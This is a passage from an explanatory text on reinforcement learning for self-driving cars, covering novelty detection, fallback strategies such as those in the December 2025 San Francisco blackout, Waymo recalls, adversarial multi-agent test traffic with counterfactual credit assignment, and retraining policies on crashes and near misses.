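One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to train several value networks from different random starting points and compare their estimates. The estimates are similar where the networks have had plenty of training data and may differ where they have not. On a dry road, five networks might value accelerating in front of the truck at between 0.9 and 1.0. On snow, their estimates might range from −30 to 1.0. A cautious car could use the lowest estimate for each action, and would then probably brake. However, networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same error, so similar estimates are not necessarily correct.

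A density or novelty score is based on the scene instead of the action. The car compares its current input with its training inputs, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest ones, and raises an alarm if none are similar. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues mention two further signals in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*. A separate network can estimate the probability that the recommended action will end in catastrophe, and a policy can predict the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average.

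A novelty score measures how much a situation differs from the training data, not how dangerous it is. It could flag a parked lorry carrying a giant carnival figure, even though the car can simply drive past. It would miss the oncoming car at 14 metres per second, because oncoming cars are familiar, even though turning in front of this one causes a crash. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design by Musau and colleagues that checks for danger directly. It computes which states the vehicle could reach within a short time and, if any of them is unsafe, hands control from the learned policy to a separate safety controller. This method can detect familiar dangers, but only those that the calculation covers.

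Rarity also makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose one scene in 10,000 calls for a fallback, and a detector catches 99% of those scenes but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. If each alarm makes the car brake hard, the detector may cause more crashes than it prevents. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that excessive emergency braking can lead to rear-end collisions, and that measures of uncertainty can become unreliable when conditions differ from those in training.

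The roadworks planner *WZPlanner* showed that unreliability in one unfamiliar town, where it detected work zones with an F1 score of only 0.08 at the confidence threshold it had learned in familiar towns. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score to 0.36, although the predicted outlines stayed the same. The network had found some of the work zones but assigned them confidence below the original threshold. That threshold was therefore too high for the new town, though even 0.36 is a poor score.

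### Falling back, and asking for help

A car that detects trouble can slow down, follow its lane by simple rules, pull over, ask a remote human for help, or switch to another learned policy. Lecerf and colleagues developed policy switching for a left turn through traffic approaching at 20 metres per second. The best policy under normal conditions speeds up and crosses in front of the first oncoming car. They trained a second policy with a penalty for following a similar path, which encouraged it to slow down and cross between two cars instead. If the sensors become less precise, crossing in front of the first car may be too risky while the slower crossing still works. With the second policy ready, the car does not have to find an alternative while driving, but someone must have foreseen that one would be useful.

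Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it can be the wrong one. Lecerf describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a machine avoids risk so strictly that it takes no action. A stationary car may also block other road users.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 p.m., however, requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

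In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on autonomously, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

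The fallback looks less successful in the city's figures. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to the company's hotline, mostly on hold. The 96% figure does not show how long the cars blocked the road before they moved, and the city had no access to that information.

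Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports him. The cars had encountered dark signals before, and asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but this time hundreds of cars needed help at once. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving them in a particular order. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in help requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, which lets cars there proceed with fewer confirmations.

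### Roadworks, floods and school buses

Recall documents describe several other failures in Waymo's fleet. The documents on roadworks and school buses do not attribute those failures to reinforcement learning, although Waymo uses it in training.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into closed freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles. It states that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy addresses both causes, and the cars now also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

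A separate recall in 2026 concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA, on faster roads the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Before it had a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps. The tighter limits keep the cars away from many floods but do not make the policy better at handling them.

The school-bus failures are harder to explain by rarity, since American drivers meet stopped school buses every school day. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the failures to an August change in how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles,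 and it had not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

The immediate cause was different in a later incident, where a car stopped and sought help, as a cautious design requires, but received a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, which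 has not yet determined the probable cause.

Most of the school-bus incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo had completed the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator therefore opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

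## Test traffic that cooperates to make the car fail

Waymo learned of its trouble with school buses and roadworks from cars already on the road. Engineers can look for such failures earlier in a simulator, but a policy that has mastered ordinary driving seldom fails in ordinary simulated traffic. One approach is to keep the policy fixed and train the simulated traffic to make it fail. Ayvaz and colleagues compare this to chess, with one controller moving all the simulated road users as its pieces and the car under test as its opponent.

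Ayvaz and colleagues let each test vehicle choose its own action from its own view of the scene. In their experiments, a vehicle can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or hold its course. A single controller would therefore have to choose among 5³ = 125 joint actions at each step for three vehicles, and 390,625 for eight. Letting each vehicle choose separately avoids this but raises the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which test vehicles to reward when the car under test crashes.

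### Individual and shared reward

A test vehicle receives a reward of 1 if the car under test hits it front-first and a penalty of 1 if it collides with another test vehicle. Only frontal collisions by the car count, so a test vehicle gets no reward for ramming the car from behind.

In a hypothetical example, the car under test is following a test car in the right-hand lane. A test truck draws level on the left, and a third test vehicle is 200 metres behind. The test car in front brakes. The car under test can't move left because the truck is in the way, so it hits the car in front.

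With individual rewards, the car in front receives 1 and the truck receives nothing, even though the crash depended on the truck. This gives the truck no incentive to block a lane, and it would receive more by getting hit itself. Ayvaz and colleagues call this reward scheme the fully competitive setup.

Another option is to give every vehicle the sum of the individual rewards. The truck then earns 1 for blocking, but the vehicle 200 metres behind also earns 1, and would have done so whether it had braked, accelerated or swerved. Training therefore makes that vehicle more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. Researchers call such agents "lazy" because they collect rewards for work that others did. Shared penalties have the same problem. If two test vehicles collide and each loses 1, every vehicle in the scene receives −2, including those not involved. For any one vehicle, most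 of the shared reward is noise produced by the others, and the noise tends to grow with their number.

### What the others would have earned

To tell the truck from the bystander, Ayvaz and colleagues ask, for each test vehicle, what reward the others would have received without it. If the others would have caused the crash anyway, that vehicle should get no share of the reward.

Let *C*ᵢ(*s*) be the discounted reward that the others would collect from state *s* onwards if vehicle *i* vanished at that moment and they carried on with their own policies. At each step, vehicle *i* receives the shared reward *r* plus a correction:

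$$r'_{i,t} = r_t + \lambda \left[ \gamma\, C_i(s_{t+1}) - C_i(s_t) \right]$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets the strength of the correction. The paper writes the same thing with a potential function equal to −*C*ᵢ. The bracket compares how the others would fare if the vehicle vanished before the step with how they would fare if it vanished after. If they would fare better in the second case, the vehicle has just done something useful that will last even if it now disappears.

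The formula counts the reward in the next state in full and discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a crash in the third state from now is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start.

The crash happens with or without the bystander. The bystander's *C* is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 one step later, 1 just before the crash, and 0 once the episode is over. The first two corrections are 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The last is 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the shared reward.

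Suppose the truck closes the gap during the second step, after which the car under test has no time to change lanes even if the truck disappears. The truck's *C* is then 0 at the start, 0 after one step and 1 after two. Its correction is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 in the second step and −1 in the third.

| Step | Shared reward | Bystander, corrected | Truck, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
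| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The bystander's total falls to 0, while the truck keeps the full 0.81. The truck also receives its reward in the step in which it closed the gap, whereas under plain sharing it would have received it only at the crash. If the truck had been necessary until the last moment, its *C* would have been 0 throughout, and it would have received 1 in the third step, again for a total of 0.81.

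The car in front was also indispensable to the crash, so it keeps 0.81 as well, because the corrected rewards do not split credit among the vehicles. The method works less well when either of two vehicles would have been enough to cause the crash. If two trucks block the lane, one behind the other, removing just one still leaves a crash, so both totals fall to 0, even though removing both trucks would have prevented it.

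An older technique, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, also holds the other agents fixed, but it estimates what would have happened if this agent had acted differently. Ayvaz and colleagues instead remove the vehicle altogether. They consider it an advantage that their correction depends only on collaboration between vehicles and contains no knowledge about driving, so testers could use it for other tasks.

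### Why the best policy stays the same

Changing a reward can easily change what an agent ends up learning, as the boat that circled a lagoon for points showed. This correction is safer because it cancels out over an episode. If the episode lasts *T* steps, the discounted corrections, before scaling, add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma\, C_i(s_{t+1}) - C_i(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T C_i(s_T) - C_i(s_0)$$

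Every value of *C*ᵢ between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next, and with the same discount both times. The sum collapses like a telescope. Nobody can earn anything after the episode has ended, so *C*ᵢ(*s*_T) is 0, and the corrected return is

$$G'_i = G - \lambda\, C_i(s_0)$$

where *G* is the shared return. The starting positions and the driving of the others determine *C*ᵢ(*s*₀). Vehicle *i* cannot influence it, because it describes a world without vehicle *i*. Subtracting the same number from the return of every policy that the vehicle might adopt leaves their ranking as it was, so the policy that was best under the shared reward is still best. What changes is how soon, and how clearly, the vehicle learns which of its actions mattered. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed corrections of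 this form, known as potential-based reward shaping, in 1999.

The argument depends on the other vehicles' policies staying fixed, but in the experiments they were all learning at the same time. One network controlled all of them, so a change to one vehicle's policy also changed the others' policies and *C*. A second network estimated *C*, and its estimate may not be exactly 0 at the end of an episode. The training therefore only approximates the conditions for the guarantee.

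### Two networks

Computing *C* exactly would mean simulating the rest of the episode at every step, once for each vehicle, with that vehicle removed. Ayvaz and colleagues avoid this by training a helper network to estimate *C* alongside the network that chooses the test vehicles' actions.

At each step of training, the simulator moves the real scene forward. It then removes one test vehicle and simulates a single step in which the action network chooses actions for the rest. The helper learns from the reward in that step through the Q-learning update described earlier. The program does the same from the next real state, because the correction needs *C* before and after the real step. It repeats the removal several times to get a steadier estimate. The action network then learns from the shared reward plus the correction.

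Both networks are small by current standards, with 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output for each of the five actions. Training ran for 200,000 time steps. The method requires extra simulation, but far less than playing every scene to the end would.

### The 2023 experiment

The researchers worked in a modified version of a very simple driving simulator, with several maps. They first trained a driving policy among normally behaving vehicles, then froze it and trained test traffic against it under individual, shared and corrected rewards. To compare the three, they ran the trained traffic from 10,000 random starting positions and added up the shared reward. The total is the number of crashes involving the car under test minus twice the number of collisions between vehicles in the test traffic.

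With the correction at full strength (λ = 1), many of the trained agents scored around 5,800, and the rest scored about the same as agents trained with individual rewards. Ayvaz and colleagues call this a "mild win" over individual rewards and report a clearer advantage over plain sharing. They note that results still varied between agents and describe the evaluation as very preliminary.

The comparison is better evidence that laziness is a problem than that cooperation helps. Sharing the reward without a correction apparently did worse than not sharing it, so the benefit of a common goal did not make up for the confusion about which vehicle had achieved it. With the correction, cooperation did slightly better. In such a simple simulator, one braking car may often be enough to cause a crash, so a second vehicle can add little.

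A score of 5,800 is also hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean 5,800 crashes and no unwanted collisions, or 7,800 crashes and 1,000 unwanted collisions. Ayvaz and colleagues did not compare their traffic with random traffic, examine how many of the crashes a better driver would have avoided, or retrain the driving policy on the crashes.

### Finding the culprits by replay

Four years earlier, *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) tackled the same problem with a different experiment. After each failure, Wachi's program replays the scene with the car under test and one test vehicle at a time. If the car still fails, that vehicle is a class 1 contributor. The program then tries the remaining vehicles in pairs and, if necessary, in larger groups. The number of replays rises quickly, since ten test vehicles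 need 10 replays one at a time and another 45 in pairs. Wachi argues that small groups are enough because most accidents involve few vehicles.

This procedure tests whether a vehicle was sufficient for the failure, whereas removing a vehicle tests whether it was necessary. The two tests give different results for the two trucks that block the same lane. If the failure also requires a braking car in front, each truck can produce it together with that car, so both trucks count as class 2 contributors and earn a reward. Under the 2023 correction, neither truck would receive a reward.

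Wachi also gave each test vehicle a personal reward for driving sensibly, which the vehicle lost if it crashed or arrived late. He tested the method in a driving simulator on a two-lane, one-way road. The car under test followed a set path by fixed rules and kept its distance from the nearest vehicle. It failed if it had an accident or reached its destination very late. With two test vehicles and 1,000 episodes for each design, the failure rates were as follows.

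| What the test cars learned from | Car under test failed | Test cars failed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 5.2% | 3.0% and 2.0% |
| Reward for the other car's failure only | 100% | 98.1% and 98.2% |
| Both rewards, without credit assignment | 6.9% | 2.5% and 2.9% |
| Both, with credit for being close to the car | 56.7% | 1.7% and 2.1% |
| The same, with replays to find contributors | 69.2% | 3.1% and 3.3% |
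| The same, with extra training on failures | 84.5% | 3.2% and 3.4% |

Test cars rewarded only for the other car's failure drive into it, which teaches an engineer very little. Adding the personal reward stops the ramming, but without credit assignment it also stops almost all the failures. Most of the improvement comes from crediting the right vehicle at the right time. The last design also addresses the curse of rarity by storing failures separately and drawing half, later three quarters, of each training batch from them. Without credit assignment this hardly helped, and the car under test failed in only 8.5% of episodes.

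In one example, a test car made the car under test hit a rock without touching anything itself. These gains are far larger than those in the 2023 experiment, but the opponent was much weaker because it followed only a few rules and drove on a single road.

### Limits on aggression

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, argue that a personal reward of this kind is too restrictive. If each test vehicle also has to pursue its own journey, the traffic never forms many of the arrangements that would expose a fault in the car. Their system, STARS, specifies only what the test vehicles must not do. It aims to reward a crash only if the car under test is at fault.

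STARS uses a simple substitute for fault. The test traffic gets a reward of 10 when the car under test collides with any vehicle, and a vehicle in that traffic is penalized 10.5 whenever it accelerates or brakes beyond a threshold or changes lanes. A single lane change therefore turns a successful attack into a net loss of 0.5. The penalty rules out the crudest attacks, but it doesn't determine who was to blame. It also excludes crashes in which another driver changes lanes normally and the car under test fails to respond, which are among the failures an engineer would most like to find.

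The traffic learned to cooperate within these limits. In one merging scene, a test vehicle on the main road stays a suitable distance ahead of the car under test while another joins from the ramp. This prompts the car to change lanes, and it hits a vehicle slightly behind it in the next lane. On a highway, two test vehicles block the car from the front and the side until it tries a risky overtake between them.

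Liu and colleagues then varied the number of attackers and ran the tests against four driving policies. At merges, a policy trained by deep Q-learning crashed in 6.8% of episodes with one attacker, 13.0% with two and 31.0% with three. A policy trained by policy gradient crashed less often, in 0%, 3.2% and 4.2% of episodes. When they reduced the number of attackers, they turned the others into ordinary vehicles, so the increases don't simply reflect heavier traffic. This is better evidence for cooperation than the 2023 comparison, but adding attackers did not always raise the crash rate. Against one planning method on the highway, the rate was 76.1% with two attackers and 72.8% with three.

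In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. They took a driving policy from earlier work, where it had crashed in 5% of such episodes, and trained the surrounding vehicles as a "red team", the military term for the side that plays the enemy in an exercise. The collision rate rose to 75% with one interfering vehicle and 85% with several.

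They place two constraints on the red team. The first is a filter that removes illegal manoeuvres and deliberate collisions before a vehicle can choose them. The second, which they call a soft constraint, penalises a red-team vehicle that fails to interfere promptly, for example when the car under test changes lanes, and the penalty grows as the danger recedes. The soft constraint therefore encourages interference, much as the counterfactual correction discourages laziness.

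Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the collisions a careful driver could have avoided. The jump from 5% to 85% shows that the policy had learned to handle one kind of braking but could not cope with traffic trained to defeat it. It does not measure how often the car would crash on a real road, because real drivers do not train to make it crash. Zhou's master's thesis, *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also builds limits on aggression into multi-agent testing. Zhou finds that several learning vehicles uncover more complex accidents than one but require more computation.

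### Learning positions, scripting manoeuvres

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) does not reward crashes, so it avoids the question of who caused them. Its test vehicles learn to approach and surround the car under test. This training takes place in a bare simulation without roads and needs about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Once a vehicle is in position, fixed rules take over and produce manoeuvres, such as cutting in and then braking, that are modelled on American studies of what happens before crashes. Another rule makes a test vehicle brake if it gets too close to another vehicle or leaves the road.

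Three such vehicles faced a rule-based driving policy on seven types of four-lane road. The largest gain was at T-intersections, where the method caused a safety violation in 11.1% of runs, compared with 4.7% for vehicles that had learned separately. Liang and Zheng's headline 136.2% improvement comes from this result. At merges the rates were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.0%. Liang and Zheng write that the separate learners had the same basic manoeuvres but do not say whether they also had the scripted pre-crash patterns, so part of the gain may come from the scripts rather than cooperation.

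Five experienced testers rated the realism of a sample of the scenes from 1 to 5, and the median was above 4 for every type of road. In one low-rated scene, a slow vehicle seemed to block the car under test on purpose, because the rule against collisions was making it brake for a crash ahead. In several recorded failures, two test vehicles hit each other and the car under test then ran into the wreck.

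The violation count also includes behaviour without a collision, such as reversing on the road or driving off it. Liang and Zheng acknowledge that in some of the complex scenes the car could not avoid a violation even though it reacted promptly. Such a scene may be realistic and still not reveal a fault in the driving policy.

Their results are also a reason not to rank driving policies by a single set of attackers. The policy trained by reinforcement learning failed more often than the rule-based one on every type of road, but in the STARS experiments, the two policies trained by reinforcement learning performed better than the two planning methods. The policies, simulators and attackers all differed, so neither result shows which approach to driving is safer in general.

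### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Limits on the test traffic make its behaviour more plausible, but they cannot establish that a crash was avoidable. That depends on what the car under test could still have done. Suppose it is travelling 10 metres per second faster than a test vehicle that cuts in ahead of it and then holds its speed. If *v* is the difference in speed, ρ the reaction time and *b* the braking rate, the car needs a gap of at least

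$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 metres to avoid a crash. If the test vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, a crash shows a fault in the driving policy, but at 10 metres it mostly shows that the test vehicle cut in too late.

Including unavoidable crashes in the results inflates the crash count. Liu and colleagues warn that using these crashes to improve a policy may also make it overly cautious, because the only way to avoid them is to stay away from other vehicles.

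In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) present CARS, a system that trains test traffic to cause crashes the car under test should have avoided. They compare the car with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard taken from a United Nations regulation on automated driving. If the model would have avoided the crash in the same situation, they count the crash as the car's fault. By this standard, the car was at fault in 88.7% of the crashes CARS produced in recreated city traffic, about twice the share for the best competing method.

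The answer depends on the assumed driver. In the example above, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need a gap of 23.3 metres, so the crash at 20 metres would be unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they repeated the assessment with two other reference models. The car was at fault in 79.7% of the crashes under one and 97.1% under the other. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of the crashes, and only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three. In the remaining quarter or so, fault depended on the choice of model.

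CARS was less successful in places unlike those in its training. The share of crashes that counted as the car's fault fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. The lower figure at roundabouts may be partly due to the reference models, which respond mainly by braking, because braking offers fewer ways to avoid a crash when vehicles are on curved paths. CARS also uses only one attacker at a time. Another vehicle can take over as the scene develops, which happened in 12% to 16% of runs, but the attackers do not work together. Nobody has yet shown that traffic as cooperative as that in STARS can achieve a similar share of crashes that an independent standard would judge avoidable.

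### Does learning beat chance?

This training is worthwhile only if it finds failures that random changes to the traffic would miss. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this for MORLOT, an earlier testing method that had reportedly beaten random testing. A single learning program controlled the weather, a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the car to make a well-regarded driving network break any of six requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions.

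The researchers discovered that the original comparison had counted collisions differently for the two methods. It used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT, but the default setting for random testing relied on the calculated distance between objects, which often stayed slightly above zero when they touched. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 four-hour runs on each of three routes. Under the default setting, random testing found an average of 1.7 violations on the straight route, compared with 6.15 for MORLOT. With the sensors switched on, random testing found 6.2, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on all three routes.

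Giamattei and colleagues traced MORLOT's weakness to its design. MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with a separate row for every exact combination of positions, speeds and other values. The same combination hardly ever came up twice, so the program could seldom use what it had learned. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as signs, because the reward for getting close to them was high, but the car never hit one.

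They then replaced the table with a neural network and gave it one goal, a collision between the car and the vehicle in front. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. This was again partly because the network was rewarded at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer together. It learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the car, which reduced the distance but seldom caused a collision on the left-turn route.

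Even the successful attacks varied little. On two routes, the program learned to crash the front vehicle into a roadside obstacle so that the vehicle's rear stuck out into the lane, and the car under test then hit the vehicle. Failing to avoid a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane is a real and serious fault, but once engineers know about it, they learn little from more examples.

The replication tested a single learner, so it does not refute the case for cooperation, but it shows that a small difference in how researchers count collisions can make one method appear to beat another. The multi-agent experiments have received less scrutiny so far. Liang and Zheng did compare their method with random traffic, which caused violations in only 0.1% to 5.4% of runs, depending on the type of road. Their method's advantage over random traffic is large, but they measured it in one simulator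 and defined failure as involving at least two nearby vehicles, which favors a method that surrounds the car.

### What a carmaker made of it

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 published testing methods to 21 practitioners at an established carmaker. The practitioners found MORLOT's scenes difficult to interpret and doubted that a program that looks only for broken requirements would produce realistic traffic. They considered MARL-OT highly relevant because the company was training its own planners by reinforcement learning and wanted to move from fixed test scenes to traffic that reacts to the car.

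They also valued a method that uses no learning traffic. It uses a car's speed and braking distance to calculate the hardest conflict the car can physically resolve, then tests whether the driving system resolves it. This rules out unavoidable crashes by design, but someone has to work out the calculation for each type of conflict.

The practitioners judged the methods from summaries at a workshop, so their approval shows interest rather than success in practice. They saw several obstacles to adoption. Many of the company's test scenes were recordings that engineers could not freely alter, and its simulation tools did not yet support large-scale changes to traffic. Methods with many stages would be hard to fit into existing work. They also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, since each research group chooses its own simulator, driving policy and definition of failure.

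## Retraining the policy on crashes and near misses

Finding a failure improves safety only when engineers use it to change the driving policy. Shuo Feng, who helped develop the dense reinforcement learning described earlier, told Michigan Engineering (2023) that test traffic could also speed up training, creating a "symbiotic relationship between testing and training". This combination is usually called closed-loop adversarial training. Simulated attackers look for situations that the current policy handles badly, the policy trains on those situations, and the attackers then adapt to the new policy.

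### One round of retraining

Suppose a search in a simulator finds that the car hits a truck that cuts in and brakes. The search starts from a frozen policy and records the position and speed of every road user in the seconds before the impact. It can fail by returning crashes that no driver could have avoided or that only a fault in the simulator makes possible.

One recording is too little to train on, because a network can memorise it. Engineers therefore vary the scene. The truck might cut in 15, 20 or 25 metres ahead and brake harder or more gently, on a wet or dry road. If the variations are too narrow, the policy still learns only one scene, but if they are too wide, many will be harmless or impossible to survive.

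Retraining updates the policy's existing weights using a mixture of the new scenes and ordinary driving. The mixture must contain enough new scenes to correct the failure, but too many will make the policy lose skills it already had.

Engineers then test the new policy on the original crash, variations it has not seen, failures they repaired in earlier rounds, and ordinary traffic before deciding whether to keep it. These tests become unreliable if engineers reuse the same scenes in every round, because they gradually select policies that suit those scenes.

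The next round of retraining needs a new search for crashes and near misses, because attackers trained against the old policy exploit weaknesses that the new one may no longer have. If the new policy crashes less often under the old attacks, that may only mean that the attacks are out of date.

### Why fixing one failure creates another

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, describes a "seesaw problem" in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. After a policy is trained to solve one problem, he says, "another unanticipated side of the same problem" or an entirely new problem appears.

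This can happen even in a policy with two weights. Suppose the car's braking, in metres per second squared, is

$$b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where *x*₁ is 1 if the vehicle ahead is slowing and *x*₂ is 1 if another car is following closely. The right response to a slowing vehicle is 6 if nobody is behind and 3 if somebody is, because harder braking would cause a rear-end collision. With weights of 3 and 0, the policy always brakes at 3. It copes when a car is following but hits the vehicle ahead when the road behind is empty.

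Retraining on that failure alone raises *w*₁ to 6 but leaves *w*₂ at 0, because *x*₂ is 0 in every training scene. The car now brakes at 6 in both situations, and the car behind runs into it. Weights of 6 and −3 would handle both, but training can produce them only if it includes both situations. A real network has millions of weights, and each affects the car's behaviour in many situations.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, measured the effect of such retraining on 1,708 simulated scenes from recorded urban driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. Guan and Li retrained all its weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, using scenes in which it had driven unsafely, and compared the resulting policy with one produced by their method from the same training data.

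| | Original policy | Ordinary retraining | Policy editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenes repaired, out of 244 | – | 111 | 117 |
| Safe scenes that became unsafe, out of 1,464 | – | 593 | 13 |
| Unsafe scenes in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Ordinary retraining fixed almost half of the policy's failures but introduced so many new ones that the total about tripled. The policy's efficiency score rose while its scores for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules fell, so it had not become too cautious.

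However, the comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage. The training data contained only scenes in which the original policy had failed, and the retraining lacked the term that developers often add to preserve the original skills or penalise large departures from the original policy. The 593 new failures show how severe forgetting can be without such protection.

### Correcting the policy without changing its weights

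Guan and Li avoid most of the forgetting by freezing the original policy and training a second network to correct it:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here π(*s*) is the original policy's output, δ(*s*) is the correction, and *g*(*s*) is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate should open only if the original policy would eventually crash from state *s* but a correction could still bring the car back to a state the original policy can handle.

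To find the states that the original policy can handle indefinitely, which form its "feasible set", the program starts with every state that is safe at present. It then repeatedly removes those from which the policy's next action leads out of the set. It scores states by how quickly the car could return to the feasible set:

$$G(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the feasible set} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \beta \max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

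The function *f*(*s*,*a*) gives the next state, and β works like the discount factor in the return. A state's score is lower the more steps it is from the feasible set, and is 0 if the car cannot get back to that set. The correction network learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores. It only has to learn how to return to the feasible set, because the original policy still does the ordinary driving.

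In one test scene, the car slows for a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car keeps slowing and the two collide. The correction network intervenes three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds, and speeds the car up enough to clear the other vehicle by 53 centimetres at the closest point. Removing either of the first two interventions causes a crash. However, the other vehicle followed its recorded path whatever the car did, and a real driver might have reacted when the car accelerated.

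In theory, the method keeps the car safe starting from any recoverable state, provided that the two sets are exact and the current state and action fully determine the next state. But neural networks only estimate the sets, and the 13 new failures suggest that the gate sometimes opens when it should stay shut. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which falls to 43% when these failures are included. In scenes that the original policy had handled safely, the gate was open only 1.2% of the time, which explains why the method preserved so much of that policy's driving.

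### What a near miss adds to a crash

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University changed the training data instead, using near misses as well as crashes. They released their code in July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024) and published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

From a crash alone, the policy can learn which action failed, but not which one would have worked. Suppose a truck cuts in and the policy is equally likely to brake gently, which ends in a crash and a return of −100, or hard, which ends in a near miss and a return of 0. The average return is −50. A method that compares each attempt with the average makes hard braking more probable, because its return is 50 above the average, and gentle braking less probable. If engineers keep only the crashes, every return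 equals the average of −100, so the method has no basis for changing the policy. A method without that comparison would still make gentle braking less probable, but it would make every alternative more probable, including accelerating.

Near misses can also protect against the seesaw problem, because they are dangerous situations that the policy already handles. In the two-weight example, including a scene with another car close behind would have kept the policy from learning to brake too hard.

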